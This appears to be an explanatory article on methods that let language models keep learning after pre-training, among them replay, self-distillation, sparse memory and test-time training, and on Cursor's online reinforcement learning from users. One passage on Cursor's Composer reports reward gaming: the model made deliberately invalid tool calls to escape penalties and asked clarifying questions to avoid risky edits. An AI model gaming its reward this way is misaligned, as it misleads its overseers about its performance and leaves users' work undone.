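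Training on other languages at first helped most models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The decline was small compared with the collapse of the robots. It also appeared when three of the models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task can't be the only cause. Dormant units don't fully explain it either, because they didn't increase in the model that deteriorated most.

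Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

In the formula, T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training and P is the number of weights. A model ten times as large can train on about 6.7 times as much text before it starts to lose plasticity. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives a limit of 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues, which the paper cites, that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after pre-training on more than 2 trillion tokens.

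For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives about 60 trillion tokens, roughly four times as many as Meta used for its Llama 3 model of that size. This is a very long extrapolation, to a model more than 200 times as large as any in the experiment. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer who freezes a model after pre-training may never encounter the problem, but a model that keeps training while in use could eventually reach the limit. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation and stronger limits on the weights as possible remedies, but they have not yet found a single cause to target.

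## Which methods let a language model keep learning?

For large models, forgetting is probably a more urgent problem than loss of plasticity. Some researchers retrain the whole network in ways that limit forgetting, and some change only a small part of it. Others build networks that update some of their own weights as they process text.

### Continual pre-training with replay

The most direct approach is to resume pre-training on new text instead of starting from scratch. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) tried this with models of 99 million to 6 billion weights. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. They then trained one of the models, with a billion weights, on Arabic and Japanese.

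The researchers kept all the earlier text on disk. In different runs, old text made up none, a quarter or half of each batch, the set of examples used for one update of the weights. To learn 100 billion new tokens, a model has to process 133 billion tokens if a quarter of them are old, and 200 billion if half are. Replay therefore takes 1.33 or 2 times as much computing power as training on new text alone, and a developer could have used the same power to train a larger network.

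The model with 560 million weights finished with an average loss of about 3.3 across the three languages without replay, and about 3.0 when half of each batch came from old text. A model almost twice as large came close to the lower loss without any replay. Training takes about the same compute in both cases, because the larger model has about twice the weights and the smaller one processes twice the text, but the smaller model needs less compute to run afterwards.

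Abbes and colleagues then fitted curves to the results for all sizes. Going from no replay to 25% replay reduced the loss more than using the same computing power for a larger network. Going from 25% to 50% also reduced the loss, but less than a larger network would have. The first step increases the computing power needed by a third, and the second increases it by half.

Abbes and colleagues combined replay with a method called Reptile. Every 500 batches, Reptile keeps only a tenth of the change made to the weights over those batches. In theory, this favours weights at which learning from one batch also helps with the others, and it requires almost no extra computing power. With Reptile, and with old text making up a quarter of the training data, the 6-billion-weight model averaged 76.8 on three benchmarks of common sense and medical questions. A model of the same size that trained on all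 three languages mixed together averaged 72.6. This is surprising because researchers usually treat mixed training as the ideal that replay is meant to approach. Abbes and colleagues suggest that the order of the languages may have worked like a curriculum. However, the combination brought no substantial average gain at 1 billion weights, so the advantage may not be general.

These experiments are the strongest evidence that a language model can learn from very large amounts of new text and retain the old. They don't show that it can learn a job, where far less text is available. An office that produced a million tokens of documents a day would need about 270 years to supply 100 billion. Each model saw each language only once, in a fixed order, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't track what happened to the models' factual knowledge.

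### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Training a model to imitate examples of good work tends to erase its old skills. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but needs a score for each attempt, which is harder for a workplace to supply than a few thousand examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which needs only the examples and trains the model on its own outputs.

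The method uses two versions of one model: a student that sees only the task, and a teacher that also has an expert's answer in its context. The student writes its own answer. At each token of that answer, the training program moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's probabilities at the same point. By the end of training, the student should behave as if the expert's answer were in its context.

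Suppose that a user asks an assistant to add a meeting to a calendar, and the student has to choose a command:

| Next command | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the calendar | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 |
| Create an event | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with the last column as the reward. If the student starts searching the calendar, it receives a penalty at that token rather than after the finished answer is graded. The feedback is only as good as the teacher, which is the same network with a better prompt.

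They tested the teacher on tasks that require choosing the correct software command. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights solved 42 per cent of them unaided and all of them with the matching demonstration in its context. They read 50 of its chains of reasoning and found every one valid, so it was not just copying. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. By the rule from *RL's Razor*, training towards such a teacher should cause less forgetting.

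In the main experiment, the same 7-billion-weight model learned tool use, chemistry questions and medical reasoning one after another. With SDFT, it improved on each new skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped as soon as training on the next one began. Three skills is a short sequence, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that some loss of earlier abilities remains.

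Another test used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Some questions were directly about the articles' content, and others required the model to apply it, for example by naming countries that needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
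| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Training on the text of the articles alone taught the model very little. SDFT came close to the model with the article in its prompt but didn't beat it, so its practical advantage is that nobody has to find the right article and add it to the prompt each time. SDFT also depended on questions and answers that GPT-5, a much stronger model, had written from the articles. When the teacher had only an article and not the answer, the share of completely correct answers fell to 75 per cent.

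SDFT works better with models that are better at learning from context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but scored 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for much larger models, but the experiment didn't test any above 14 billion. Training took about 2.5 times as much computing power as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student model has to write an answer for every example.

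SDFT can also preserve a model's way of reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model that writes a long chain of thought, answered 31.2 per cent of the medical questions correctly before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples without chains of thought shortened its answers by almost a third and lowered its score to 23.5 per cent. SDFT on the same examples barely shortened the answers and raised the score to 43.7 per cent. However, the researchers had difficulty using SDFT to teach a model to reason at length if it didn't already do so. The student learns only from what its teacher does, and putting a demonstration in the teacher's context doesn't change its behaviour that much.

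Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even when their own context contained no text. Excluding the first few tokens of each answer from training removed most of these phrases. The demonstrations came from experts or stronger models, which is a harder problem for learning on the job. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and ordinary user conversations to future work.

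Shenfeld and colleagues say that two other papers proposed the algorithm independently at about the same time. One of these, on reinforcement learning through self-distillation, shares two authors with the SDFT paper, including Shenfeld, so it is weak evidence of an independent discovery. The other came from a separate group. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that this group's teacher sees the correct answer to a mathematics problem, whereas SDFT aims to add new knowledge. The group's finding that the technique improves mathematics therefore doesn't confirm that it prevents forgetting.

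Work on self-distillation grew rapidly in 2026. *iSDFT* (September 2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution at every token. It calls this the "maximum-plasticity choice" and develops a variant that uses the teacher's information more selectively. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to learning on the job. The method extracts general lessons from a model's interactions during deployment, trains them into the weights through self-distillation, and then repeats both steps with the updated model.

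### Models that write their own training data

SDFT needs someone to supply demonstrations. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) instead describes training a model to write its own training data. The researchers compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam to make them easier to learn. Their system, SEAL, has two loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. In the outer loop, the program samples several self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one whose copy scored highest on the questions.

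Zweiger and colleagues tested this with a Qwen 2.5 model of 7 billion weights and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The scores are the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly without seeing the passage:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
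| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

As in the test with the disaster articles, the model learned almost nothing from the plain text alone. Notes restating the text helped a good deal, even before the model had practised writing them. Learning to write better notes added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 for 200 passages together. SEAL's notes were slightly more useful than GPT-4.1's, though GPT-4.1 is a far larger model, probably because SEAL had practised writing notes for this exact purpose.

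SEAL can choose a training procedure as well as write text. In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights was given puzzles from ARC, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model decided how to create extra examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the grids, and set the learning rate and the number of training passes. The test had only eight puzzles, with five plans for each. After practice, 29 of the 40 plans (72.5 per cent) led to a correct solution, compared with 8 (20 per cent) before practice. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only saw the examples in its context. The researchers had chosen puzzles that a model of this size could solve with suitable training, and it solved all of them with a procedure designed by people.

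SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. When the model updated itself on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined, though they didn't collapse. Training the model to write self-edits is also slow, because each self-edit requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A typical reward in reinforcement learning requires only a single run of a scoring model or a simple check of the answer. The SQuAD experiment had two rounds of 50 passages with five self-edits each, or 500 trials, which would take four to six hours if run one after another.

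The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and workplace documents rarely come with them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model write the questions itself while the passage is still in its context, but they haven't tested this. If the model misunderstood the passage, it might reward itself for learning the misunderstanding.

### Low-rank adapters

SEAL makes its updates with low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, which are a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the model then uses

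W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8 per cent as many, yet their product is a correction to the entire matrix.

A developer can remove an adapter and get back exactly the original model. A company could also keep a separate adapter for every customer. But while an adapter is in use, it affects how the model processes every token, including those unrelated to the new material. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, therefore argue that training only a small number of weights doesn't by itself prevent interference. SEAL's gradual forgetting is consistent with this.

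### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Interference should be smaller if new facts change only weights that other inputs rarely use. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing type of network that has such weights. Most of a transformer's weights are in feedforward layers, which use all their weights on every token. The researchers replaced one of the 22 feedforward layers in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but both are trainable weights. For each token, the layer does four separate lookups, each of which finds the 32 best-matching keys, and combines their values.

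Even so, a batch of text can touch as many as a million slots, and some of them do general work such as handling grammar. Training every slot that a batch used still caused forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula from search engines that finds the words characteristic of a document:

score of slot i = (share of this batch's lookups that used slot i) × ln[(N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1)]

N is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of ordinary pre-training text, and nᵢ is how many of them used the slot. Suppose slot X receives 0.5 per cent of the lookups in a new batch, and 900 of the background batches also used it. Its score is 0.005 × ln(1,001/901), or about 0.0005. Slot Y receives 0.2 per cent of the lookups, but four background batches used it. Its score is 0.002 × ln(1,001/5), or about 0.011, roughly twenty times slot X's score. The training program changes the slots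 with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

In the main test, models learned 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz, one at a time, and the sparse method changed 500 slots at each step. The researchers then measured how far the models' scores had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions unrelated to the new facts:

| Method | Fall in the NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
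| Fine-tuning all weights | 89% |
| Low-rank adapters | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. Some facts needed very few slots. Updating 25 slots was enough to teach the model that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The advantage also held when the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one at a time.

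The comparison is not perfectly even. The adapters and full fine-tuning ran on a standard network, which started with a lower score than the network with the memory layer. For the sparse method, Lin and colleagues also used a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. They report that the sparse method still forgot less when all the methods used the same one. The memory layer can't fully explain the reduced forgetting, because fine-tuning all the weights of the network with that layer led to severe forgetting. Choosing which slots to change seems to matter most.

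The method doesn't solve sample inefficiency. To teach a single fact, the researchers trained on 64 paraphrases of it at once. They also don't know how much the memory can hold. If every fact needed 100 slots of its own, a million slots would be full after 10,000 facts. Facts can share slots, so the real limit may be much higher, but interference could return as the memory fills up.

Goyal and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a small independent test. They replaced three feedforward layers in a finished Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion weights with memory layers. This made the model much worse at first, and they had to train the new layers on general conversations before it could write coherent text again. Sparse updates then taught it trivia faster than full fine-tuning did and damaged its mathematics less. This agrees with the original finding, but they didn't test adapters,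 and full fine-tuning taught the model so little that it may have been a weak baseline. They also tried a new rule for selecting slots, which helped with one set of questions but led to slightly more forgetting with another.

All of this concerns facts, which an agent could also look up in a database. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their real aim is a model that improves at skills such as programming through experience, where it is unclear what the model would look up. They haven't yet tested whether a skill can be confined to a few slots. That may be harder than confining a fact about a cat, which is rarely needed elsewhere, because careful debugging might depend on slots the model already uses for many other tasks.

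### Titans and memory through surprise

In all the methods so far, a developer decides when to train. Other researchers build a small amount of training into the network's ordinary operation. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, adds a long-term memory to a transformer whose attention covers only a limited stretch of recent text. The memory is a small neural network whose weights change as the model reads.

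People tend to remember events that violate their expectations, so Behrouz and colleagues make the size of each change depend on surprise. The memory tries to predict a token's value from its key. The gradient of its loss, written ∇ℓ, says how the error would change with each weight, and it is large when the prediction was badly wrong. After token t, the memory's weights M become

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, where Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

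Here xₜ is the token, θₜ sets the weight of the current surprise, and ηₜ sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over. The method carries surprise over because the text just after a surprising event is often worth remembering, even if it isn't surprising itself.

Suppose a memory has a single weight, M, which starts at 0, and that θ is fixed at 0.25 and η at 0.5. An unexpected token produces a gradient of −4, so the surprise, S, is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and M rises to 1. The next two tokens are exactly as expected, so their gradients are zero. But η carries over half of the previous surprise each time, so S is 0.5 and then 0.25, and M rises to 1.5 and then 1.75. The actual model calculates η and θ from each token, so it can learn to set η close to zero when the topic changes. The full design also includes a decay term, which gradually clears old contents to make room for new ones.

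Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed transformers with the same attention window and modern recurrent networks, which also compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. It was competitive with transformers that could attend to the entire text. The tests included language modelling, common-sense reasoning, DNA sequences and finding a specific item in inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which presents an independent implementation, says the original results were hard to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

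### End-to-end test-time training

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, do without a special memory or measure of surprise. Their model just continues to train on next-token prediction as it reads. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, it compares its predictions with the actual text and adjusts its weights once:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the loss over the block)

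Here η is the learning rate. The model's attention covers only the most recent 8,000 or so tokens, so anything it retains from earlier text must be stored in its weights. Only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each is paired with a second layer that stays fixed, which protects what the model learned in pre-training.

This works well only if pre-training prepares the weights for it. During training, Tandon and colleagues let the model update itself on each document, measured its loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to lower that loss. In a small experiment on networks without attention, updating ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, but with starting weights prepared this way, the network predicted text almost as well as one with full attention. A developer therefore probably can't get the same benefit by switching on updates in an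 existing model.

The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, it had a slightly lower loss than a transformer with full attention. At that maximum length it was also 2.7 times as fast, because the work for each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Lower loss didn't mean better recall, however. In one test, the models had to find a number hidden somewhere in a long text. The table gives their success rates beside the share of the text that fits into the attention window:

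| Length of text (tokens) | Share within the window | Window only, no updates | Window with updates | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 43% | 43% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 28% | 28% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 5% | 5% | 86% |

The model found the number about as often as it fell within the window. The weight updates improved the model's general predictions, perhaps by recording the text's subject and style, but didn't help it recall this kind of detail. Tandon and colleagues see this as a natural result of compression, like a student forgetting the exact words of a lecture but keeping the intuition. An assistant that has to remember an invoice number would still need attention or a database. A related method that updates a memory by predicting values from keys, much as Titans does, did just as badly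 on this test. That is hard to reconcile with the strong retrieval results in the Titans paper, though the two papers used different models and set-ups.

### What remains after the document ends

Although these networks change their weights in use, they don't keep what they learn as an employee would. Tandon and colleagues' model returns to its starting weights for each new document. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents another memory of this type, explains that typically no learning or skill carries over to an unrelated context once the memory is cleared. It therefore uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training". The methods mainly offer a form of in-context learning that takes less compute.

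Larger models already use this idea in that limited role. Tandon and colleagues point out that if the memory is a simple linear function, this kind of update reduces to a known design called DeltaNet. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tested an extended version of DeltaNet at large scale in its language model Kimi Linear, which uses the updates to process long texts efficiently.

Simply leaving out the reset would bring back the problem of forgetting. *Nested Learning* (2025), on which Behrouz also worked, proposes a network whose parts change at different rates. Its architecture, Hope, replaces the usual feedforward layers with a "continuum memory system". One part might change every thousand tokens, another every hundred thousand and a third every ten million. The fastest part could follow the current conversation, while the slowest would change little over months of work and so keep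 what many conversations have in common. This resembles the theory of a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex, but with a range of speeds instead of two.

*Nested Learning* tests how the number of levels affects a model's use of long texts, compares Hope with transformers and recurrent networks, and discusses how a developer could turn an existing pre-trained model into a continual learner. These tests are laboratory benchmarks. Actual use would be harder, because the model would have to select what to move from its fast weights to its slow ones out of months of mostly routine conversations, without anyone marking the important parts.

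## Could learning after deployment replace larger pre-training runs?

A company with a fixed amount of computing power can pre-train a larger network, or pre-train a smaller one and keep training it after deployment. If this later training can substitute for pre-training, larger pre-training runs become less necessary. But if a better base model learns more after deployment, the two are complements, and companies will want more of both.

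### Knowledge that no corpus contains

The argument for substitution starts from the fact that some knowledge isn't in the pre-training data. For example, a dispatcher at a haulage firm knows that one customer's loading bay floods in heavy rain and that another always orders too few lorries. Nobody has written this down, the firm wouldn't publish it, and the dispatcher might struggle to put some of it into words, so even a network a hundred times as large wouldn't learn it in pre-training.

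Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts how AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out any expertise the doctors couldn't express. Pre-training has made such interviews unnecessary, but it has a similar limit because it still depends on what people have recorded.

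Using a model also produces new data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argue that human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and coding. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on real-world consequences, such as a student's exam results, rather than on a person's opinion of an answer. Unlike a fixed corpus, which runs out, this data becomes more useful as the agent improves and attempts harder things.

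One difficulty for this argument is how much experience a learner needs. According to Transformer, Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and they still sometimes drive in circles inexplicably. The article's author learned to drive in about 50 hours. At 30 miles an hour that is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had more than 130,000 times as much real practice. Unlike a large fleet, a single workplace can't collect that much experience.

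### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel suggested to Sutskever that a model could reach superintelligence by pooling what its copies learn in different jobs. If 100 copies worked in parallel for six months, about as long as Patel guessed a new employee at SSI needs to become productive, the combined model would have 50 years of work experience.

The argument assumes that each copy learns about as well as a person and that the developer can combine the results without losing much. No public system meets the first condition. Sutskever replied that if one did, he expected strong pressure to use it everywhere, but he found the pace of growth hard to predict because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also thought countries with friendlier rules would grow faster.

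### What a better base model adds

The opposing view is that learning in use depends on pre-training. SDFT, for example, worked better on larger models because they learned more from the demonstrations in their context. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, which makes a widely used AI code editor, describes a more direct test. Cursor gave a Qwen model with 30 billion weights three different amounts of extra pre-training, mostly on code. It then fine-tuned each version on the same small dataset and applied the same reinforcement learning. The versions with a lower loss on code earned higher rewards. This is a small version of the comparison that OpenAI has not published for its own models, although it varied only the extra pre-training, not the size of the original run.

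Larger models also seem to learn more from each example. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. The larger models reached a lower test loss from the same data, though the efficiency gains began to level off above 32 billion weights. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined the best scores developers had achieved by post-training models of various sizes. These scores rose steadily with pre-training compute, whereas the base models' own scores often didn't. A base model's test results may therefore understate how much its pre-training will help later.

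Cursor found that its coding agent, Composer 2, improved during reinforcement learning both in its average score and in its score for the best of several attempts at each problem, which suggests that it had become able to solve new problems. Some researchers believe instead that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If so, the base model would limit everything learned afterwards.

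### Comparisons at equal computing power

A larger model also takes more computing power to train and run, so learning faster doesn't by itself make it the better use of that power. To compare models fairly, researchers have to hold total computing power constant. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula that predicts the reward from any division of a computing budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. If the total budget grew tenfold over that range, reinforcement learning would get 14 times as much computing power and pre-training nine times as much. The best model size also increases with the budget.

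*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also assigns the largest share to pre-training. In its theoretical model, the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget and then falls, so the trend in the small models may not continue. Better pre-training also makes it worth spending more of the remaining budget on reinforcement learning instead of imitation, as one would expect if pre-training and reinforcement learning complement each other. Sutskever told Patel that, judging by posts on Twitter, companies already spent more on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, because long attempts use a lot of computing power and each yields little learning. If this hearsay is right, the industry is operating well outside the range these studies cover.

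Extra training is a better substitute for larger pre-training when it uses text from the field in which the model will work. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) compared models that continued their pre-training on specialised text with models that continued on general text. The advantage of specialising grew with model size, although the researchers had expected it to shrink because larger models have room for both kinds of knowledge. At 14 billion weights, the specialised model predicted text in its field better than the general one while using 4.3 times less computing power. Specialised models also lost less of their earlier knowledge. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) argues that developers who want a separate model for each of several fields need only a small amount of shared pre-training before they train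 each model separately.

So relevant data can replace a good deal of general training. But in both studies the developer had a large collection of text from a whole field before training started, far more than a law firm would have for teaching a model its own habits. The specialised models also started from general ones, so the savings don't account for the first pre-training run. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes and colleagues trained models on one language after another and found that a larger network was eventually a better use of computing power than more replay.

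None of these experiments compares a large frozen model with a smaller one that keeps learning from its users. To make that comparison, a developer would have to give both models the same total computing power, including what the smaller one uses after release, and test them on the users' own work.

### How Cursor's models learn from their users

Cursor offers the best-documented example of a commercial language model that learns from use. It began with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

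0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has −0.15. A model trained on this reward learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. Cursor chose to change Tab itself, which already had a detailed representation of the code. It could instead have added a separate program to filter out weak suggestions, as GitHub's Copilot apparently did in 2022.

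The formula for adjusting the weights is valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in that time.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor later applied the same approach to its agent, Composer. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce the computer quite accurately, but the user is much harder to simulate, so Cursor trains Composer on interactions with real users. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version to make sure it hasn't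 got worse, and releases it.

| | Tab (2025) | Composer 1.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from users | Whether they accept a suggestion | Whether edits stay in the code, dissatisfied replies and other reactions |
| Shortest time between updates | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Measured changes | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits that persist +2.28%, dissatisfied replies −3.13%, waiting time −10.3% |

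Tab's gain is narrower than it looks because it came almost entirely from making fewer useless suggestions. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. The improvements in Composer's edits were small, and Cursor gave no margins of error. Still, they came from a comparison involving real users, which is better evidence than a benchmark that may not resemble their work.

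The amount of data Composer needs also limits what we can conclude from these results about learning on the job. An office that produced a million tokens a day would take almost three years to produce one billion, and Composer uses billions for a single update. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say it takes large batches to see progress. Cursor's models keep learning after release, but they need a lot of data to do so, and they learn what many programmers have in common. This is Patel's pooling on a modest scale, with every copy doing the same job.

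The models also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor counted the invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, who notice when their work doesn't get done. But users' complaints can correct the model only if the reward reflects them, and in both cases Cursor's engineers had to intervene.

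### Data from use in the next large run

Cursor kept pursuing larger models after using online learning. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much computing power.

The two companies released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk described it as being in the same class as Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how programmers and agents worked with code and software tools, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in total. A popular product can therefore generate data on the scale of pre-training, which weakens the expectation that private data will add little. But much of this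 data may be less informative than its size suggests, because the total would include agents' own output and repeated readings of the same files.

The next two versions received more training both before and during reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says that a longer run of supplemental training produced a stronger foundation for the later stages. Grok 4.7 then had a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, its score on CursorBench 4.0, Cursor's test of software engineering, rose from 40.4 to 46.3 per cent. Both changes came at once, so the score doesn't show which mattered more. Cursor seems to regard a larger base model and more reinforcement learning as complements, since it chose both when it could have continued with frequent updates to a smaller model.

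### Serving, merging and privacy

Cursor gives all its users the same updated model. The dispatcher's firm would want its own version, which is expensive to run. A processor has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so providers process many users' requests in a batch and use each reading for all of them. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes. If 100 customers share them, one reading can produce a token for every customer, but if each customer has a fully retrained copy, the provider needs 100 readings and 14,000 gigabytes of memory.

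Low-rank adapters avoid most of this expense. The provider runs the whole batch through the shared weights once, then adds each customer's small correction. An adapter with 0.8 per cent as many weights as the model takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, so 100 adapters and the shared model need roughly 250 gigabytes. Notes are even cheaper because they are stored as text and don't change the weights. However, adapters don't prevent forgetting, and if customers' adapters stay separate, what one customer's copy learns won't help other customers.

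A developer could try to pool what the copies learn by merging their changed weights. The two-weight network shows why this can fail. Suppose both weights start at zero. One copy learns task A, where the input (1, 1) should give 2, and ends with the weights (1, 1). Another learns task B, where the input (1, 0) should give 3, and ends with the weights (3, 0).

| How the copies are combined | Weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 3) |
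|---|---|---|---|
| Add the changes | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Average the weights | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 |
| Train on both sets of examples | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

Each copy had solved its own task perfectly, but in this example both simple ways of merging them give wrong answers on both tasks. Merging can work when the changes interfere less. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses merging to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions after further training. But combining two versions of one model is easier than combining a thousand that have each learned a different job.

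Training one model on everyone's examples gives the right answer in the table and is closer to what Cursor does, but it requires customers to hand over their data. A firm might let a shared model learn better coding habits from its staff, but not the firm's prices or unreleased designs, which could turn up in the model's answers to a competitor. Keeping such material out of the training data takes care. Cursor admitted that an earlier copy of its own code got into Grok 4.5's training data by accident and gave the model an advantage of unknown size on Cursor's benchmark.

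Pooling therefore works less well for knowledge that firms want to keep private, which is where the argument for learning in use is most persuasive. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. These would protect private knowledge better if each version stayed with its organisation, but each would have to learn from much less data.

### Buying expert knowledge centrally

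Developers could instead pay experts to provide the missing knowledge before release. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months to build a business on this idea, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He thinks language models generalise poorly because most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets, and he expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion to fill the gaps. His first products cover photographs of laboratory experiments and complex bioinformatics analyses. He says GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds at these analyses only about 30 per cent of the time.

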